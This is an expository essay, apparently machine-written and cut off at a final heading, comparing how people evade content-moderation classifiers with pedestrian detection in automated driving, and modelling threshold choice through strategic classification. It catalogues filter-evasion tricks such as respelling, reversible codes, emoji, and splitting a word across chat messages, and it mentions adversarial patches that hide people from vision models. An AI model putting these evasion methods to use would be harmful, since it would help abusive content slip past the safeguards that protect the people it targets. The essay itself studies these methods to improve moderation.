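# How people adapt to escape classification: content moderation compared with machine perception

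## Who gains from being misclassified

A classifier is a system that assigns inputs to classes. The classifier in an automated car uses camera images, and in many cars radar or laser returns, to identify pedestrians ahead. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts containing hate speech, which they then remove or pass to a human reviewer. This work and the rules behind it are called content moderation. Engineers train both kinds of classifier on labelled examples. Both can miss something that belongs to the class (a false negative) or report something that does not (a false positive).

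Almost everyone crossing a road wants the approaching car to detect them, whereas someone who posts abuse wants the platform's classifier to miss it and can keep rewording the post until it does. Engineers have learned a good deal about making machine perception safe, but they have mostly assumed that nobody is trying to avoid detection, and only part of what they have learned applies when people are.

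### Definition, true label and output

Both classifiers are based on a class definition, a written statement of what belongs to the category. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". Under this definition, someone pushing a bicycle across the street is a pedestrian until they get on it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes a far longer definition in its hate speech policy, *Hateful Conduct*. At its core, this definition covers direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of characteristics such as race, religious affiliation, disability or sexual orientation. The category boundary is the line between what a class definition includes and what it excludes.

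An input's true label is the one a person would give it by applying the definition correctly with all the relevant facts. The classifier's output is an estimate of that label, computed from pixels or text. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing, makes the same distinction between the ground truth and the scene a vehicle perceives, which is an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it.

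A Kenyan case shows why it is useful to keep the three separate. During the 2022 elections, a Kikuyu word for people who gape at the world in confusion spread as a term for a certain kind of voter. Meta's staff judged that it met the company's definition of a slur, a word that will "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" on the basis of a protected characteristic, and added it to a list of slurs in January 2024. About a year later, a Facebook user applied the word to a politician's supporters. Meta's software detected and removed the comment and put a strike on the account, and a human moderator upheld the removal on appeal. The Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's content decisions, disagreed in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. It found that by then many Kenyans used the word for blind political loyalty, whatever the voter's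 ethnicity, so it did not meet Meta's own definition. Meta had already taken the word off the list in July 2025, after questions from the Board.

The software had applied the list correctly, and the Board did not dispute the definition. The mistake was in the labels people had assigned to the items on the list. Training the software more on that list would have made it repeat the mistake more reliably.

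Machine perception also has categories that are hard to define, but people crossing the road do not try to exploit the gaps in them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that nobody can fully specify "pedestrian" in formal terms, because a rule that mentions legs, a torso, arms and a head needs a definition of each in pixels, and nobody has one. Engineers therefore rely on examples, which follow no common scheme. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) derived object categories from a legal text, and these only partly matched the categories in the usual benchmark datasets.

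### Insufficiencies and what triggers them

A system can do harm even when nothing in it has broken. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and recognises two kinds, insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes these as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, respectively. An insufficiency of specification exists when, for instance, the system cannot process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor.

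Either weakness can have no effect for years, until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, sets off a hazardous reaction. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the confusion, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception. When a system misses an object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) counts the object itself as part of the triggering condition, along with any other contributing factors, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

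In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation into 3.2 million Teslas fitted with the driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the regulator was concerned that the camera-based system had failed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impaired its view. Nine incidents might be connected with the problem, including one that killed a pedestrian, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine if it had been installed at the time.

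That estimate reasonably assumes that the sun would have been in the same position. Low sun does not become more frequent on the roads where a car handles it badly, or brighter after an update. An engineer can therefore list the triggering conditions, measure how often each occurs, improve the system against them and expect the improvement to last as long as the roads stay much the same.

The same calculation is a less reliable forecast for posts. A platform can run a new classifier over last year's abuse and correctly count how much more it would have caught, but once the classifier is in use, writers see its outputs and adapt. When a post disappears and the account gets a strike, the writer tries another wording. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) treats algospeak (wording altered so that people understand it and automated moderation does not) as a product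 of this back-and-forth between writers and moderators. An odd spelling that defeats the classifier is also a triggering condition, but how often it occurs depends on the classifier, because writers will use it more wherever it works. An error rate measured before release is therefore likely to understate the rate afterwards. Strategic classification is the formal study of this dependence, in which the people being classified change themselves, with some effort or expense, to get a better result.

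ISO 21448 covers human behaviour such as a driver falling asleep while the assistance system steers, but it excludes people who intend harm. For that reason, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, does not discuss security.

### Who pays for a miss

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected her, but according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the perception system failed to settle on one consistent class for her, so the vehicle could not predict where she was going. Another pedestrian died in Arizona in 2023 in a crash involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, and Tesla settled the lawsuit that followed (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*).

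On the road, a person whom the classifier misses suffers the most, while the manufacturer loses far less. Both want the classifier to recognize the person. Pedestrians, if they adapt at all, mostly try to make sure they are seen by wearing reflective jackets, carrying lights, or waiting until a driver has looked at them.

The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* describes a short video, posted by a Facebook user in Brazil in May 2025, in which a monkey emoji stood for Black footballers. Twelve people reported it, but Meta's automated systems and human reviewers left it up, and it drew over 22,000 views. The misclassification benefited the poster, who kept an audience, and harmed the people the post demeaned. In their model, Fillies and colleagues assume that a malicious poster wants to reach as many readers as possible while giving the moderation system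 as little as possible to detect.

The contrast is sharp, but it does not divide people neatly into honest pedestrians and dishonest posters. Some people want to avoid detection by surveillance cameras, which use much the same kind of person detector as cars. In moderation, *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a taxonomy of coded language, warns that vulnerable users encode what they write for legitimate self-protection, and that coded language does not by itself indicate harmful intent. Someone may mask a word because the filter keeps deleting harmless posts that contain it. A platform that treated evasion itself as evidence of hate speech would punish that person along with people who are hiding actual hate speech.

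### Disguise, boundary shift and boundary dispute

A man walks down the road in a shirt that carries an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model miss or misread what it is placed on. The detector misses him. This is disguise, which means changing the input so that the classifier errs while the input still belongs to the class. He is still a person within a road, neither occupant nor rider, so the definition already covers him. Adding "including persons in patterned shirts" to it would not help, and the classifier has to improve instead.

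The monkey emoji was also a disguise. Meta's policy already prohibits dehumanising comparisons with animals, in written or visual form, and the Oversight Board found that the Brazilian post violated it. The Board therefore asked Meta to audit the training data of its automated systems and keep adding fresh examples of hateful emoji use, rather than to create a new prohibition. But Meta's classifiers had identified the content and taken no action, and people then reviewed it and left it up. "A better classifier" therefore has to mean a better decision process as a whole, including reviewers who know the language and the region.

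Some people want the opposite error, a report of something that is not there. A figure printed on a board might make a car brake for a nonexistent pedestrian. Researchers call this an appearing attack, and call the patterned shirt a hiding attack. The misread road sign in ISO's example has the same effect by accident. In moderation, the equivalent would be getting a rival's harmless post taken down, perhaps by luring the rival into using a listed word. The Kenyan commenter lost a comment for five months over one such word, with no enemy involved. The person who gains from a false detection is usually not the person classified, who in this case wants an accurate output as much as any pedestrian does. The remedy is again a better classifier, but a system that flags on weaker evidence to catch disguises will also flag more innocent inputs.

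In a boundary shift, the classifier makes no error. Suppose a forum bans a list of insults, and some of its users begin to call a minority "teaspoons". The word expresses the same contempt, and the targets understand it, but it is not on the list, so a classifier that allows the post is correct under the definition as written. More training on the list will not help. Somebody has to rewrite the definition, by adding the word or by describing what such words do. The closest example in perception is ISO's uncommon road sign, although nobody designed that sign to evade the specification.

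Whether a case counts as boundary shift therefore depends on how the rule is worded. Meta defines a slur by a word's effect, so "teaspoons" might qualify as soon as the usage caught on, and a classifier that missed it would be making an ordinary error. The same difficulty arises with dog whistles, which have an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for a few.

In a boundary dispute, people disagree about whether something should be in the class. The standard example is a reclaimed slur, a word that outsiders have long used to demean a group and that members of the group now use among themselves with affection or pride. The same word can be abuse or affirmation depending on the speaker and the setting. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) starts from this observation and attempts to detect reclaimed uses automatically.

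Asking members of the targeted group may not settle whether a post is hate speech, because they often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) took 100 posts for each of three slurs and asked members of the targeted communities whether each post should be reported as hate speech. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study was small (21 completed sets of annotations), recruited through professional networks in AI, and gave the annotators no training. Missing information about the writer can't explain much of the disagreement, since agreement on reporting was still only 0.18 when annotators judged the posts as if the writer belonged to the group, compared with 0.15 when they judged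 them as if the writer were an outsider.

More training data cannot resolve a disagreement of this kind, because the labels would reflect the same disagreement. Someone with the authority to settle it has to do so. Meta decides for its own platforms, subject to review by the Oversight Board. Under its written policy, Meta allows slurs that people use self-referentially or in an empowering way if the intention is clear, and may remove the post if it is unclear. Companies also change such decisions. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed comparisons of women to household objects as an example of dehumanising speech, but the current version does not.

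Critics can dispute where Meta drew the line, but removing a post that its rules allow is still an error. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five such removals, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. In the Greek case, a drag performer had used a slur to describe themselves in a podcast interview. In the Indian case, a video told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name contains a caste term. In Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), the company accepts that it removed all five posts in error, because its rules already contained an exception that allowed them.

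## How writers change words to escape moderation

The simplest automatic filter compares each post with a list of banned words, and a writer can get past it by changing one letter, which readers hardly notice. Filters built on language models are harder to evade because they also use the surrounding text, but the writer still has to find a change that readers can undo and the software can't.

*Beyond Surface Forms* sorts these changes by how a reader recovers the meaning, not by topic or the writer's motive. The researchers started from earlier taxonomies and linguistic theory, then added classes for posts that didn't fit until a fresh sample of 300 posts required no new ones, which left them with eleven. The last column of the table, added to their taxonomy here, shows whether each operation disguises a listed word or replaces it with a new sign that is not on the list.

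| Operation | Mild example | What the reader must know | Effect on a word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | "w33d" for "weed" | What the word normally looks like | Disguises a listed word |
| Sound substitution | "seggs" for "sex" | How the substitute sounds when read aloud | Disguises a listed word |
| Compression | "DV" for "domestic violence" | The abbreviation, and usually the topic | Disguises a listed phrase |
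| Reversible code | Every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet | The rule | Disguises a listed word |
| Reassigned sign | "Accountant" for a sex worker | A convention learned from other users | New sign |
| New word formation | "Covidiot" | The source words and how they combine | New sign, sometimes with a listed word inside |
| Alias | "The Rock" for Dwayne Johnson | Who goes by that name or fits that description | New sign |
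| Circumlocution | "That kind of content" for pornography | The context | No fixed wording to list |
| Metaphor and metonymy | "Snow" for cocaine | The resemblance or association | New sign |
| Pictures | An emoji in place of a letter or a thing | What the picture shows, or what its name sounds like | Either |
| Change of language or script | "Muerte" for "death" | The other language or script | Disguises a word if the list covers one language |

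### Disguised words and new signs

A program can often undo the changes that disguise a word by turning 3s back into e's, deleting stray punctuation, or checking whether an unknown spelling sounds like a known word. Whoever maintains the list needs rules for restoring words but doesn't have to add each disguised spelling. A reader who doesn't know the rule for a reversible code sees gibberish, while a program that tries the common rules can recover the original exactly. Detecting that the text is encoded is harder. Abbreviations are less certain because one like "DV" has several expansions, so both reader and program have to guess the meaning from the topic.

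Correcting the spelling of a code word such as "accountant" does not reveal its hidden meaning, because it is an ordinary word spelled correctly. A reader who does not know the convention will take it literally. Outsiders are more likely to understand a metaphor such as "snow" for cocaine, because the two look somewhat alike, and a language model with general knowledge may make the same connection. In another kind of code, a harmless phrase stands for a harmful one with the same initials. A filter that expands those initials to the harmless phrase will miss the harmful meaning when the writer intends it.

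Circumlocution replaces a word with a phrase whose meaning depends on context. "That kind of content" means pornography in one conversation and cookery videos in another, so adding the phrase to a blocklist would be useless.

Writers use emoji in several ways. An emoji can replace a letter inside a word, which is a form of respelling. It can stand for a thing or an insult, like the monkey emoji in the Brazilian football video. It can also serve as an instruction. *Beyond Surface Forms* describes a left-pointing arrow which means that the neighbouring string should be read backwards.

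Writers also combine operations. Of the 1,737 coded expressions the researchers marked in their data, 257 (14.8%) used more than one. For instance, "161" stands for "Anti-Fascist Action". Writers shorten the phrase to AFA, then replace each letter with its position in the alphabet. Each extra step makes the expression harder for a filter to detect, but fewer readers understand it.

When a platform bans disguised spellings, writers have a reason to switch to new signs. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in videos that glamorise eating disorders. After platforms banned the obvious tags, users replaced letters in them with symbols. When platforms banned those variants too, some users adopted tags that already had an innocent use, such as "#3D", which resembles "ED", short for eating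 disorder. A platform can block a misspelled tag with almost no effect on anyone else, but blocking "#3D" would also block people who post three-dimensional models.

As with "teaspoons", whether a new word or symbol changes what a rule covers depends on the rule's wording. A rule against promoting eating disorders covers a video tagged "#3D" as much as any other.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle starts out like a reassigned sign, but its innocent use continues alongside the coded one, and the speaker depends on that innocent use. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) note in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* that researchers have studied dog whistles mainly in political speech.

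Suppose a candidate for mayor promises to keep the town "for people who remember it". Most of the audience hears nostalgia, but a few have used the phrase on their own forum for months to mean driving out recent immigrants, and they think the candidate is promising to do that. If a journalist asks about it, the candidate can point to the ordinary meaning, and that answer is more believable because other people use the phrase innocently.

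Most algospeak lacks this deniability. People rarely type "w33d" by accident, so the spelling is evidence that the writer wanted to hide the word. Algospeak is also meant to hide a message from software but not from readers, whereas a dog whistle hides it from most people as well. Sending a post with a dog whistle to a human reviewer therefore helps only if the reviewer knows how the group uses the term.

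A classifier then receives identical texts with different correct labels. Say 1,000 posts contain the candidate's phrase and 50 use it in the coded sense. If the platform removes them all, 950 removals are errors, and if it leaves them all up, it misses 50. More training on the wording won't help, because the wording is the same in both groups. Only other information can improve the results, such as who is speaking, to whom, and what else the post contains. Reclaimed slurs also have both a harmful and a harmless use, although the harmful one is better known.

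Shaveet and colleagues give an example of how the rest of a post can clarify an ambiguous tag. A short video shows an empty bowl while a slow song about wanting a perfect body plays. The text on the screen reads "breakfast", and the only tag is "#3D". Each element looks harmless on its own, but someone who knows the community recognises the combination at once. The researchers propose a continually updated collection of such videos, annotated jointly by people who have recently encountered this material and clinicians who can judge whether it promotes an illness. They are still building it, so nobody yet knows how much it would improve detection.

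### Does a list of mechanisms help a language model?

If writers keep inventing words but reuse the same few operations, a description of those operations should stay useful longer than a list of words. *Beyond Surface Forms* tests part of this idea on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all in English. Two annotators marked every coded expression. They decided whether an expression was coded before they assigned it to a class, so it did not have to fit the taxonomy to count.

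Three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4) then classified each post by whether it contained coded language. Each model was tested with six prompts, of which one had no taxonomy, four had taxonomies from earlier research, and one had the new taxonomy. Apart from the taxonomy, the prompts had the same instructions and the same four worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy without a taxonomy | Range across the four earlier taxonomies | Accuracy with the new taxonomy |
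|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 0.766–0.805 | 0.843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.788–0.823 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 | 0.777–0.807 | 0.828 |

All three models performed best with the new taxonomy, but the gain over no taxonomy was almost six percentage points for GPT-5.4 and only one for Sonnet. On Bluesky, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 (a score that combines missed posts and false alarms) was 12.1 points higher with the new taxonomy than with the best alternative, but on TikTok it was only 0.8 points higher.

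Two of the four earlier taxonomies gave worse results than no taxonomy with GPT-5.4, and three did with Sonnet. Apparently, a model given an incomplete list of tricks is more likely to miss tricks that are not on it. For example, GPT-5.4 caught 59% of the posts containing a reversible code without a taxonomy, 32% with a taxonomy based on TikTok users' self-censorship, and 95% with the new taxonomy, which describes such codes explicitly. However, only 63 posts contained a reversible code, and the comparison used the new taxonomy's categories, which may favour it. The pattern also did not appear in a second test on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews, where every taxonomy gave better results than no taxonomy.

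The gain came from catching more coded posts, but false alarms also increased. About 900 of the 2,000 posts contained coded language. GPT-5.4 caught 60% of them without a taxonomy and 77% with the new one, or roughly 150 more posts. Its false alarms among the other 1,100 posts rose from about 74 to about 110. Its precision in identifying the exact coded words fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The researchers therefore recommend the method for a first screening and advise against using it to remove posts automatically.

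The test also does not show how well the taxonomy will last. The posts spanned about eight months, and the researchers did not check whether a prompt written at the start still worked at the end. They expect that some new expressions will recombine known operations, which the taxonomy can handle, and that new operations will require a revision.

### How often people do it

The researchers in that experiment deliberately included many posts with words that often appear in coded messages, so the 44.8% of posts with coded language can't be used to estimate how common it is. Wan and colleagues provide a figure closer to everyday use. They read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in 19, or 0.35%. The reviewers who used it wanted to warn other Chinese speakers about bad food without the owner understanding. The phrase "newspaper eat" in the paper's title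 is an example. Said quickly, the Chinese for "not tasty" sounds like the characters for "newspaper" and "eat", so a restaurant owner who reads a machine translation of those characters sees nonsense.

Such a low rate makes a screening tool hard to use. Suppose GPT-5.4 screened 100,000 posts, 350 of them containing coded language, with the error rates from the English test. It would catch about 270 of the 350 and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would read about 38 flagged posts for each one that contained coded language. The real ratio is probably somewhat better, since the uncoded posts in the test included difficult ones with suspicious words, but false alarms would still far outnumber correct flags.

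Video creators alter words far more often. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell films in Chinese. Most of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and have many more followers there. The narrator says a word normally, but the on-screen caption may replace one or more of its characters with Latin letters. A language model proposed what each altered term stood for, and Zhao checked the proposals by hand to build a dictionary of 2,067 terms.

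About 80% of the channels had altered at least one word, and 15.14% of the videos contained an altered word. Both figures are lower bounds, because Zhao counted only replacements with Latin letters, not emoji, split words or nicknames. Still, creators left most sensitive words unchanged. They altered words about killing most often, 5.5% of the time, and words about drugs and poison 4.3% of the time.

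In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated by hand 1,755 videos from Douyin and its competitor Kwai that could harm teenagers, such as those showing dangerous stunts or sexualised minors. In 11.05% of them, the creator had masked the harm with irony, a euphemism or a cheerful description, for example by labelling a dangerous stunt "Legal Channel". In 23.36%, the creator left the wording alone but diluted it with irrelevant slogans or piles of emoji, or used visual effects to cover a cigarette. The researchers found many of the videos by following keywords and authors from earlier finds, so the percentages describe this collection and not harmful videos in general.

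Zhou and colleagues report that disguised videos were more likely to survive their first month, but disguise cannot be the main reason harmful videos stay up. Of the harmful videos they identified in December 2025, 95.9% of those on Kwai and 83.3% of those on Douyin were still available a month later. At most about a third of the annotated videos used either tactic. If that share also applies to the videos they tracked, about 94% of the undisguised videos on Kwai and three-quarters of those on Douyin would have survived the month even if the platforms had removed no disguised ones.

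### Filters that show their work

On Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users, people can see when the chat filter acts because it replaces blocked text with a row of hash signs as the message appears. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million messages from four popular games, and the filter had masked something in 88,273 of them, or 4.3%. To see how people respond, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked repeatedly. Because they selected users this way, the sample shows how people evade the filter but not how many do.

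The table above lists many of the methods, such as respelling, abbreviation and using digits for letters. Others depend on the setting. The most frequent was to spread a message over several lines. In one exchange, a child said they were in sixth grade, and another user then asked for their phone number. After the filter masked one of the messages, the user split the word "number" across two consecutive messages. Neither piece is objectionable by itself, so a filter that judges each line separately won't block either. The harmful request appears only when the lines are read together, which the children did easily.

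Some users tested the filter openly. One tried to name a chat app outside Roblox, and the filter replaced the name with hash signs. The user then tried an abbreviation, and after that described how the name began and ended. From each row of hash signs, the user learned what not to type. A filter that withheld messages without notice would reveal less about what it blocks, but it would leave harmless users guessing what they had done wrong.

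Some users in the chat also had harmless motives. One wanted to tell someone that they had the same first name. Roblox masked the name, so the user reordered the sentence and got it through. Roblox has reasons to stop children from giving out personal details, but this user wasn't hiding an attack on anyone.

### Moderation that people only suspect

The people running the film channels in Zhao's study had much less information to work with. A creator whose video reaches few viewers can't tell whether the platform restricted it because of a word in the caption or people weren't interested. In one caption, the creator had replaced half of the Chinese word for "elf" with a letter.

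To find out what creators might have been worried about, Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the text through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words before posting. At least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 restored words (36%). Overall, Cizhua raised 947 flags and Check51 raised 3,116, mostly on words that creators had left unaltered.

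The comparison shows that creators were not simply following the checkers' advice and had no shared, accurate list of forbidden words. It doesn't show what Douyin or YouTube would have removed, because these checkers are not the platforms' own filters and their makers have an interest in warning too often.

Some of film narrators' caution comes from Chinese advertising law, which forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". Platforms enforce the ban against sellers. Film narrators sell nothing in most of their videos, yet they altered words of this kind more than 10,000 times. A Douyin vice-president has said that the restriction applies only to e-commerce, and that the supposed need to write "rice" for "money" is a rumour. Creators kept altering words anyway. Zhao attributes this to a lack of trust, because they had seen others penalised or their own audience figures fluctuate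 for no obvious reason, and changing a character takes little effort.

Videos with a built-in advertisement fit this explanation only in part. Creators altered superlatives more often in these videos than in others they posted the same day (3.0% against 2.2%), as one would expect where the advertising law actually applies. But they altered words about the police less often (1.3% against 3.3%), which Zhao cannot explain. Only 498 videos contained such advertisements, so the differences may not appear in a larger sample.

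Creators outside China describe similar motives. Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed TikTok users who, according to Zhao's summary, used algospeak mainly to get around moderation they considered inconsistent and biased, so that their videos would reach an audience. If a platform treated altered spelling as a sign of guilt, it would confirm these users' suspicion that moderation is unfair. Clearer rules and fewer wrongful removals might reduce this kind of algospeak, and an altered word would then be better evidence that the writer had something harmful to hide.

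Studying altered captions also misses people who avoid a subject altogether. Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any disguised names of political leaders and few terms for sexual minorities. Zhao thinks this is probably because creators consider these subjects too dangerous to mention in any spelling.

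## When adaptation pays and what limits it

A writer can disguise a post by changing a spelling, which takes a moment, or by inventing a code word, which means teaching it to readers and losing those who never learn it. Writers will do this only if keeping the post online is worth more to them than the effort and the lost readers. Strategic classification expresses this comparison mathematically.

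### A game with two players

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who find out can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The number of books then becomes a much weaker predictor, even if every parent reports it truthfully.

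Their model has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant knows the rule and may change an input before submitting it, at a cost that depends on the change. Contestant's payoff is the value of the result minus this cost. Jury's payoff is the share of inputs for which the result matches the true class of the original input. The model uses the original input because it assumes that changing an input doesn't change its true class. For example, buying books doesn't make a child a better student, and a spammer who rewords an advertisement is still sending spam.

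Contestant's best response is to leave an input unchanged if the classifier already accepts it. Otherwise, Contestant finds the easiest change that would get the input accepted, and makes it only if acceptance is worth the effort. Jury has to commit to a rule first, so its best rule is the one that will be most accurate after people have responded to it, which may differ from the one that best fits the training data.

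### Working it through with one score

Suppose a platform's classifier gives every post a harm score s and removes posts that score above a threshold t. Staying up is worth g to the writer. Lowering the score from s to t costs c(s − t)², so small changes are cheap and large ones quickly become expensive. A writer above the threshold adapts only if

c(s − t)² < g, or equivalently s < t + √(g/c).

The writer's reach, √(g/c), is the furthest a score can be above the threshold and still be worth lowering. With g = 1 and c = 4, the reach is 0.5.

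Suppose a post is harmful if its original version scores above 1, and the platform sets t = 1. For a post scoring 1.3, getting under the threshold takes effort of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. Staying up is worth 1, so the writer alters the post and is 0.64 better off. For a post scoring 1.7, the effort is 1.96, almost twice what staying up is worth, so the writer leaves it alone and the platform removes it. Every harmful post originally scoring between 1 and 1.5 therefore stays up, although a test on posts from before the classifier's release would have shown it catching all posts in that range.

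The platform can respond by lowering the threshold by 0.5. Evading the classifier would then take the writer of the 1.3 post an effort of 2.56, so that writer would give up, as would everyone else whose original post scored above 1. But the classifier would now flag harmless posts that score between 0.5 and 1. These posts are all close enough to the new threshold for adapting to be worthwhile, so their writers can tone them down, reword them or lose them.

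If all harmless writers get their posts under the threshold, the classifier is perfect by Hardt and colleagues' measure, because every harmless post stays up and every harmful one comes down. To do this, the writers must know where the threshold is and take the trouble to adapt. If none of them do, and the scores of harmless posts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the platform removes half of those posts.

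Because the reach depends on a square root, a platform that wants to halve it has to make disguise four times as hard or cut the gain to a quarter. If disguise takes almost no effort, say c = 0.04, the reach is 5, and a threshold low enough to stop adaptation would flag every post on the platform. Lowering the threshold therefore works only against changes that take the writer some effort.

### Features that are expensive to change

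A real classifier uses many features, and people trying to evade it lose much more by changing some than others. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with spam, where the loss is in how useful the message is to the spammer. Deleting a link to malware takes a second, but without the link the message no longer does what the spammer sent it to do. Changing the number of words barely reduces the message's usefulness.

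The researchers prove that a fairly simple classifier comes as close as desired to the best possible result when each version of a message has its own value and the only penalty for changing it is the value lost. The classifier ignores anything people can change without losing value, ranks inputs by what they can change only by losing a lot of value, and moves its threshold to allow for the expected adaptation. Labelled examples are used to set how far the threshold moves.

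They tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used 15 features and rated how burdensome each would be for a spammer to change. Removing links or phone numbers was rated high, for example, and adding words was rated low. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard linear support vector machine, even when spammers adapted only a little and even when the ratings it assumed were partly wrong. No spammers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how they behave. The researchers calculated spammers' responses from ratings they had chosen themselves, which they describe as rather arbitrary.

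For costs without this structure, the researchers prove that finding even a close approximation of the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists for large cases unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no fast method is guaranteed to find even a locally optimal classifier, roughly one that small adjustments would not improve. A platform can still build a useful classifier, but it can't expect to calculate the best one.

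### What people know about the threshold

The model assumes that people know the rule. Roblox players come fairly close to knowing it, because they see at once what the filter blocks. The Chinese film narrators know much less about the rule they face. They altered superlatives that apparently needed no disguise, spending effort for no gain, which a Contestant who knew the rule would never do.

Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret an unreliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can work out the rule from its results. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Because people learn such tactics gradually, the researchers suggest that an institution could tighten its threshold gradually instead of assuming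 from the first day that everyone will respond perfectly. A platform that did this would flag fewer harmless posts in the early months, when few writers have learned to evade the classifier.

### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Earlier work had judged a classifier by how well it served the institution using it. Milli and colleagues also count the cost to the people it classifies. They define social burden as the average cost that people who deserve to be accepted would have to bear to be accepted. In the example, these people are the writers of harmless posts. If their posts are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the burden at three thresholds is as follows.

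| Threshold | Harmful posts that escape | Harmless posts that must change | Social burden (staying up = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those scoring 1 to 1.5 | None | 0 |
| 0.75 | Those scoring 1 to 1.25 | Those scoring 0.75 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | None | Those scoring 0.5 to 1 | 0.17 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for a broad class of cost functions. A stricter threshold never reduces the burden, and any accuracy that an institution gains by anticipating adaptation increases it. Raising the threshold improves accuracy only up to a point, after which it makes both accuracy and the burden worse. They argue that the right choice will usually lie between ignoring adaptation and stopping as much of it as possible.

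The middle row shows why a compromise can be attractive. Moving the threshold half as far still stops half the range of harmful posts that would have escaped, but puts only an eighth of the burden on harmless writers. The exact ratio depends on assuming that the burden grows with the square of the change a writer makes and that posts are evenly spread. But whenever small changes are easy, the first bit of extra strictness burdens harmless writers relatively little.

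The burden can also fall unevenly, partly because one group's harmless posts may look more suspicious. Suppose members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves, so their harmless posts all score between 0.5 and 1. A threshold of 1 puts no burden on anyone, but at a threshold of 0.5 their average burden is 0.33, twice that of other harmless writers.

Another reason is that adapting may be harder for some people. If rephrasing a post takes twice as much effort for someone writing in a second language, their burden doubles. Their reach also shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.35, so with the threshold at 0.5, rephrasing a harmless post that scores above 0.85 isn't worth the effort.

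Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher threshold for a loan would widen the gap in burden between them. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers had to assume what it takes to raise a score, so the size of the gap in burden is only illustrative.

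Comparing error rates between groups can miss this kind of inequality. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that accepting the same share of qualified people in each group does not guarantee similar burdens. A platform might remove 5% of harmless posts from each of two groups, but to get a removed post accepted, members of one group have to replace a word while members of the other have to rewrite the whole post.

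A lower score can reflect a real improvement, though the analysis so far has treated it only as gaming. The writer of the 1.3 post might have reached 1 by deleting the insult, in which case the post no longer belongs to the class. Milli and colleagues leave such improvements out of their model, though they accept that a burden may be justified if it leads people to improve. A harm score alone can't distinguish improvement from gaming, because removing an insult and misspelling it can lower the score by the same amount.

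### A pedestrian in the same model

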